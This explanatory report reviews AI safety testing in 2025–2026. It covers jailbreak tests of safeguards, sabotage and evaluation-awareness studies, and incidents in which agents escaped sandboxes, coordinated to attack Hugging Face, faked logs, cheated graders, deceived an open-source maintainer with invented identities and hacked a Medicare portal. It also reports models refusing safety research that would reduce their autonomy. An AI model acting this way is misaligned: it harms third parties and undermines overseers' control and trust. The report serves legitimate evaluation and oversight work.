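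In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were just over 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4% even though the test found none. On a real service, almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier could raise nearly 40 false alarms for each real case.

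Once in use, the classifier raised some false alarms when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The NNSA's expertise thus contributed to a working safeguard without Anthropic having to learn the underlying secrets. The company has said much less about what NNSA staff found in their year of attacks. Outsiders know how well the filter did on its test, but not how much a Claude model without the filter could have helped someone build a weapon.

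System cards are also brief about government testing for biological risk. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each have a section of less than a page on red teaming with CAISI, which leaves little room to explain how many people took part, how long they had and what they found. The July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports UK AISI's tests of hacking and of the model's behaviour, but its headings on chemical and biological risk don't mention a government body.

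Governments may have tested Opus 5 for these risks despite the missing heading. Anthropic judged the model less capable in this field than Mythos 5, an earlier model, and may skip slow work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Anthropic ran most of the tests it reports.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says even less on this subject. None of its seven main points mentions biology, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether any government had tested the model for biological risk. Notebookcheck reported that Astra was still rated "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below its "Critical" rating for hacking.

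### Testing the safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. A tester needs Mythos 5 to find out what the model could do, and Fable 5 to find out what the public can get from it.

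Neither result can substitute for the other. The capability result, from Mythos 5, matters most if someone steals the weights or breaks the safeguards, because that person gets whatever help the unprotected model can provide. The trial by Hong and colleagues was a capability test because the classifiers were off.

Testers can measure safeguards by counting how many harmful requests get through. In one exercise, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. But a count like this can overstate protection against determined attackers. A filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests may still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of requests. Someone who finds one can then get answers to most of the 1,000. Government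 testers therefore spent much of their time in 2025 looking for universal jailbreaks.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. They tested the whole product as well as the model's individual answers, which exposed settings that let harmful material pass unchecked.

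Over those months OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses from UK AISI. It fixed some by changing the product and others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. The security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent that July were different because they concerned control of a user's computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They tested the filters for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before those models were released, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. The testers also built software that automatically improves an attack over many rounds, which turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic wrote about the work in September 2025, it was still using that result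 to improve its safeguards. Its fixes ranged from simple patches to a redesign, so the time a fix takes can vary a lot.

These accounts are good evidence that government testers found real weaknesses and that the companies fixed many of them, but weaker evidence of how secure the safeguards were by the end, partly because most of the detail comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains the purpose of the work but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Neither company published how long testers took to find a universal jailbreak at the start and end of the testing, which would have been the most useful measure of progress.

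The closest thing to such a measure is UK AISI's assessment, reported by OpenAI, that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and it argues that an ordinary attacker who set off so many warnings would probably have been banned before succeeding. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the monitoring working as well on millions of real users as it did on a handful of testers OpenAI was expecting.

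A fix can also fail when the developer releases a new model, because the new model may respond differently to an old attack. OpenAI says it now checks for this, and that it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

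## Testing how a model behaves when it acts on its own

A model that works by itself for hours, with tools and a network connection, can do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, this happened in two hacking tests. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and agents that UK AISI was testing targeted strangers on the internet.

### Ability and conduct

A conduct test, unlike a capability test, measures whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance and nobody has told it to. For example, it might measure whether the model stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work. Researchers call a tendency to act in a certain way a "propensity".

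A model that is bad at breaking into servers may still keep attacking ones its user put off limits, while a more capable model may leave them alone. Much of this difference in behavior comes from training. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of July's break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

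A model's conduct also depends heavily on the setting. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside the scope of its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of an OpenAI product instead of the brief, generic instructions the company uses to test research models. A misbehavior rate therefore means little without a description of the set-up. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks, based on an audit of what existing ones measure.

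The hundredfold drop is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even a low rate can produce many incidents if enough people use a model. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a million similar tasks would still lead to about a thousand attacks. Few customers set tasks like these, though, so the result can't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary office work.

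### A government test for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a government conduct test. The researchers tested whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. They tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Developers use models for such research, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could make later models more dangerous.

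The company in the test was simulated. Following a written scenario, a second AI model played the user and made up the replies from the tested model's tools. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the type of work, whether the tested model had a user to talk to, and whether the research would change the tested model itself. In one kind of scenario, the tested model had to write training data that would make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. Each task gave the tested model ways to do the job badly on purpose.

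An automatic grader flagged runs for possible sabotage, and people read some of them. All the runs they read were false alarms, so the researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the user knows the work isn't done.

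Souly and colleagues caution that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it, or only after a trigger the tests did not include. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so their evidence on GPT-5 is weaker. The models also sometimes recognised that they were in a test.

### When a model recognises a test

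Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In UK AISI's sabotage study, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes brought up the possibility of a test without being asked. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without written reasoning and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

Developers had already seen models remark more often during training that they were being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Sonnet 4.5. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which model is more aware. They are also minimum estimates of how often the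 models recognised a test, since a model may do so without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues, who include UK AISI staff, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each was part of a real workflow or an assessment. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

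This shows that models can often tell tests from real use when asked, but not how often they consider the question without being prompted, or whether they behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on awareness, which assumes the models answered honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's own traffic.

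Even so, a test that finds no violations can be much less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. The table shows how likely testers are to see no violations in 50 independent runs.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Violation rate in testing | Chance of 50 clean runs |
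|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 8% |
| 80% | 2% | 36% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

If a model never recognises that it is being tested, 50 runs without a violation are strong evidence that it breaks its rules less than 10% of the time. But if it recognises 80% of tests and follows its rules in those, a model that otherwise breaks them 10% of the time would still get through all 50 runs without a violation more than a third of the time. Extra runs help only if the model fails to recognise some of the tests.

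Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in real use than it did in tests.

One way to make tests harder for models to recognize is to make them more realistic. UK AISI built software that imitates a coding assistant inside Anthropic and used it to run ordinary coding tasks. The models could not reliably distinguish these sessions from the institute's real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to the models than real use did, probably because the tasks themselves were unusual.

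Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. If the task itself causes the suspicion, and would make the model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. This argument is good for a single short task but weaker for a model that works inside a real company for weeks, where it would see plenty of evidence that the company exists.

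Researchers can also look inside a model for signals linked to recognising a test, then suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the behaviour changed. But this method requires the model's weights, which government testers may not get.

### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a server on OpenAI's internal network.

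Starting on 8 July, agents found ways through that server to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to leave messages on the software server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

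Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because the flaw they had to use couldn't produce a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also took part more often when they had longer to work.

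The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the secret string that would prove they had completed a task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what the agents wrote to one another after they had the answers.

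METR also understands that OpenAI had never built the check the agents had treated as a risk. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the string, without the attack.

The agents knew they were in a test, and some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they still joined in. Knowing it is being tested therefore doesn't always make a model behave well, especially when it is trying to satisfy an automatic scorer and expects no person to object.

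OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later the agents overloaded the software server, and staff discovered that an agent had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day.

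OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the models involved had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and that they did both more often as training went on. Testers would probably have struggled to find this cause before release, because they would have needed to see the training records as well as the finished model.

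The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small-scale faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each means. Testers who rely on logs to catch cheating should at least keep a copy the model can't reach.

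METR's report is strong evidence that the agents coordinated, because the researchers had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts to compare. It is less reliable on the finer details, because the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover that question and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

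### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Four days later, agents in a routine UK AISI test began acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute had left internet access on so agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

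UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave in this test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and every run were independent, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

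In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and Scientific American reported that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

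The agent also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's vigilance had stopped them.

UK AISI attributes part of this to its own set-up. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions.

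UK AISI stresses that the public can't access these models in the configuration it tested, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings, but expects that it could become more common as models become more capable and easier to access. It advises organisations to be careful about code from outsiders.

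That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though the lack of reports from ordinary use is only modestly reassuring. UK AISI discovered its own incident about three days after the behaviour began, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic. It is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Organisations with less monitoring could also miss such behaviour.

It is also uncertain whether the agent knew that the people were real, according to the institute's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The maintainer had to deal with the malicious code either way, but if the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, its deception is weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it believed to be real.

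### Keeping tests contained

Both incidents show that a test can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by breaking through restrictions that should have stopped them, while UK AISI's agents used access that the institute had given them and did not try to break out of its isolated test machines. Better isolation would have helped in OpenAI's case, but UK AISI also needed to restrict what its agents could do online.

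Once its security team raised the alarm, UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It has since announced several changes:

- Staff must justify giving a test internet access, instead of allowing it by default.
- Cyber ranges will have detailed controls on which parts of the network an agent can reach.
- Monitoring will watch tests as they run and be able to block actions outside their scope.
- Staff will check that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it in the intended way.

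UK AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and stopped training and running the research model. It moved its research agents into stronger isolation, at first without access to outside networks.

Cutting off the internet can make a test less useful. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may do worse than it would in a real attack. The model may also recognise the test more easily. The restriction can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to break through the network restrictions. Testers who remove internet access therefore need to check that the agent can still do the task.

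In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA covered containment in their October guidance, but CAISI does not appear to have explained publicly how it contains its own tests. The NSA will also need to contain its tests when it measures hacking ability under the June 2026 order.

The order uses hacking ability to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model, so a model's conduct does not trigger a review. Two models with the same score on the classified benchmark get the same classification, even if one stays within its instructions and the other regularly attacks systems it was told to leave alone. UK AISI's simulation of out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra measured this kind of conduct, which is not part of the order's threshold.

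A model that is good at hacking can do more damage when it ignores its limits, so the threshold for hacking ability would probably catch some of the models whose conduct matters most. But a model doesn't need to be an expert hacker to deceive a colleague, delete the wrong files or falsify a report, and one that often did these things could stay below the threshold.

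## What a few weeks of testing can and cannot establish

A single success in a test or demonstration proves that a model can do something, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The same is true of tests of safeguards and conduct. For example, one working jailbreak proves that a filter has a gap, but a filter that blocks a hundred attacks may still have one. Officials often want assurance that a model can't do something, and a few weeks of testing provides only weak evidence of that.

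Evaluators need to check even successful runs for cheating. UK AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating.

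### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers run a model n times and never see what they are looking for, such as a completed attack or a broken rule. If it happens with probability p in each run, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If testers see no cases of a behavior in n independent runs, they can set an upper limit on its true rate with 95% confidence. For 30 runs or more, that limit is approximately 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

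| Runs, none showing the event | Upper 95% bound on its rate | Chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

A model that goes badly wrong once in 100,000 tasks would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 runs. Testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. But if the public gives the model ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. That rate would be a nuisance if the failures were botched spreadsheets, but a national problem if they were attacks on other people's computers.

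The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is quite true. Testers usually run each task several times, and models tend to be consistent on a given task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. If a model did the same thing in all six runs of every task, those 1,000 runs would be equivalent to only about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.3% to nearly 2%.

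Real users ask for things that testers never thought of, and attackers change their approach after each refusal. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since testers deliberately choose harder and more tempting tasks than most customers would. A separate problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which more runs of the same kind won't fix.

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each question was to draw out a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A question that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share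 of questions above a given score, plotted against that score, is roughly a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to estimate how likely the riskiest question in a much larger set was to draw out a harmful answer.

Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. That is imprecise, but much more informative than knowing only that nothing went wrong in 1,000 tries. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the experiments also relied on the model's internal probabilities for particular words, which a tester with ordinary query access may not get.

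### How far a short test understates ability

A model's success rate rises with better tools, more attempts and more computing time, although the arithmetic above treats it as fixed. If testers skimp on any of these, the test will understate what users later achieve. Testers spend much of their time on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular measured how computing time affects models' success on UK AISI's hacking tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI published in March 2026, reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the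 time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A reviewer who tested that model with only 2 million tokens could wrongly place it below a threshold.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later covered more fields. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours; with 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so a fixed budget also makes progress look slower than it is.

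Longer tasks need more tokens. In UK AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the run ended too early. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

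Extra computing doesn't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. UK AISI found that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A tight budget is therefore likely to distort a hacking test more than a written biology test.

As with the cyber ranges, time is a bigger obstacle than money. UK AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. METR could in theory finish its roughly 1,000 runs in a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff first have to get the model working, choose the software that lets it act as an agent, and try the setup on a small set of practice tasks. Afterwards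 they check the results for cheating and for attempts that ran out of tokens.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks, and called the result preliminary. The June order allows government testers up to 30 days, which would still leave them little time to build better tools and start again, whereas thousands of users can spend months doing so after release.

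A developer can save testers some of this work, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its own agent software, for the Sol evaluation. Testers can make a short test more useful by reporting scores at several budgets. If the score levels off as the budget grows, more computing probably won't change it much, though better tools might. If the score is still rising when the money or time runs out, officials should treat it as a lower bound.

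### When the tasks run out

A test can also be too easy to measure a model's abilities reliably. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (again in human working time) that a model is likely to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that results in this range are "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". METR thought its tasks could still identify a much more capable model, but not measure precisely how much more capable it was.

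The uncertainty was large even below the ceiling. In January, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and said it was worse for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons were doubling roughly every four months, so a factor of two is about four months of progress. METR added that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. A review could not reliably tell from these estimates whether a new model was slightly above or below the previous best.

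METR updated its tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people on a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments.

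Harder tasks let testers measure higher levels of ability, but they again require human judgement, which is expensive. A computer can't score a research proposal as it scores a hacking puzzle, so testers can't run hundreds of attempts overnight. They also can't rely on results from another field instead. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

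### What changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model after testers have received it. UK AISI, for example, received two checkpoints of Mythos. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. But a developer can still update a model after launch, connect it to new tools, or change its filters.

Customers can also change what a model can do, for example by connecting it to a vulnerability scanner or by having one model plan an attack and another write the code. The developer may never hear of these combinations. Test results can go out of date even when nobody changes the model. UK AISI points out that tokens get cheaper, so a small criminal group may later be able to afford a number of tokens that only a government could afford at launch.

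Testing everything again after every change would be impractical, and there doesn't appear to be an agreed public rule for when a retest is needed. It makes sense to repeat only the parts that a change could affect:

| Change after the test | What may no longer hold | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Results for ability, safeguards and conduct | Run a quick set of tests, then a full review if ability has clearly risen or the model behaves differently |
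| New tools, memory, or agents working together | Ability and conduct on long tasks | Retest with the new tools before customers get them |
| Retrained filters, or looser rules for some users | Results for safeguards | Repeat the known attacks and try new ones; ability results from the unprotected model still hold |
| New standing instructions | Conduct, and sometimes refusals | Repeat the conduct tests |
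| Cheaper computing | Ability scores that were still rising at the old budget | Rerun the hardest tasks with a larger budget |
| A new combination with outside software | Potentially any of the results | Retest if many people use it or if it produces an incident |
| Changes to the app's appearance or price per seat | Nothing | No retest |

New tools deserve the most attention, because developers can present them as ordinary product features. A model that could only answer questions when the government tested it may be able to send emails and run code a month later. If testers examined the model with similar tools, a short check may be enough.

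Two runs of the same test on the same model rarely give identical scores, so testers should decide in advance how large a difference to treat as meaningful. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a worrying rise as noise or present a chance fall as an improvement.

### Use inside the company, and the Medicare breach

Release is a late point to look for danger, because a developer's own staff use a model first, sometimes with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in October the company's median researcher used coding agents heavily enough to cost $2,400 a day at list prices. The agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A company that relies on agents this much has to give them access to systems where a mistake or sabotage could do serious damage.

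Companies may also have stronger models internally than the ones outsiders can test. The blogger thezvi, discussing a METR study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent speed-up in AI progress is clear only when unreleased models are included. Officials who saw each model just before launch would find out late what the companies already had.

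In June 2026 an OpenAI agent in internal use broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending as its assigned task. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the server of the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

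Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider breach. The damage was therefore modest, but the task was more ordinary than the hacking exercises behind that summer's other incidents, since plenty of customers might ask an agent to look up health spending.

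OpenAI told ITPro that the agent was answering questions for "an internal evaluation" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The published accounts don't name the model, so it may have been a version of one already on sale. Either way, a review of the public product might have missed the behaviour, because the agent ran in a different configuration.

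Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing what it described as "billions" of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the public mailbox for security tips at the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

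### Testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Before launch, a thief can steal a model's weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model itself can cause damage during training or internal use. Governments could test models during training, or before a company's staff start using them widely.

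Outsiders have already done some of this work. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Routine testing during training is harder to justify. The model keeps changing, so a result may be out of date within weeks, and an unfinished model may need different software and instructions to perform at its best. If each evaluation takes one to two weeks, a government team that tried to cover every checkpoint from five developers would have little time for anything else. The developer could instead run quick automated tests throughout training and call in outside testers when scores jumped, but the government would then have to trust the developer to report the jump.

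Earlier access also creates security risks. Every additional outside team is another way an unreleased model could leak, and the version testers need to measure ability may have no safeguards. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI has disclosed incidents during outside cyber evaluations in which a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet, and UK AISI had its own accident in July. Government testers should have to prove they can contain a model before they get it, especially if they want it months before release.

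The best time for one extra review is probably just before wide internal use. The model is nearly finished by then, so the results should stay valid for longer, and most of the exposure inside the company has not happened yet. The review would delay the developer's own research, but the developer could reduce the delay by letting a small group use the model on isolated machines while the tests run.

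An earlier review would probably still have missed the Medicare breach. If one run in a million led to such a breach, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. A billion of the developer's own runs would include about a thousand, and a monitor watching those runs would have a chance to catch each of them. Internal use therefore needs continuous monitoring as well as testing. The monitoring has to be quick, since OpenAI's retrospective review came too late to stop anything. Government testers could check the monitor by planting known violations among ordinary runs and measuring how many it caught and how fast.

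## How a review changes a release

Testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the results. In the United States the developer decides whether to release a model, but federal officials changed two releases in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers before its public release. Officials also reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but there is no public account of what that review changed.

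### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

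Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

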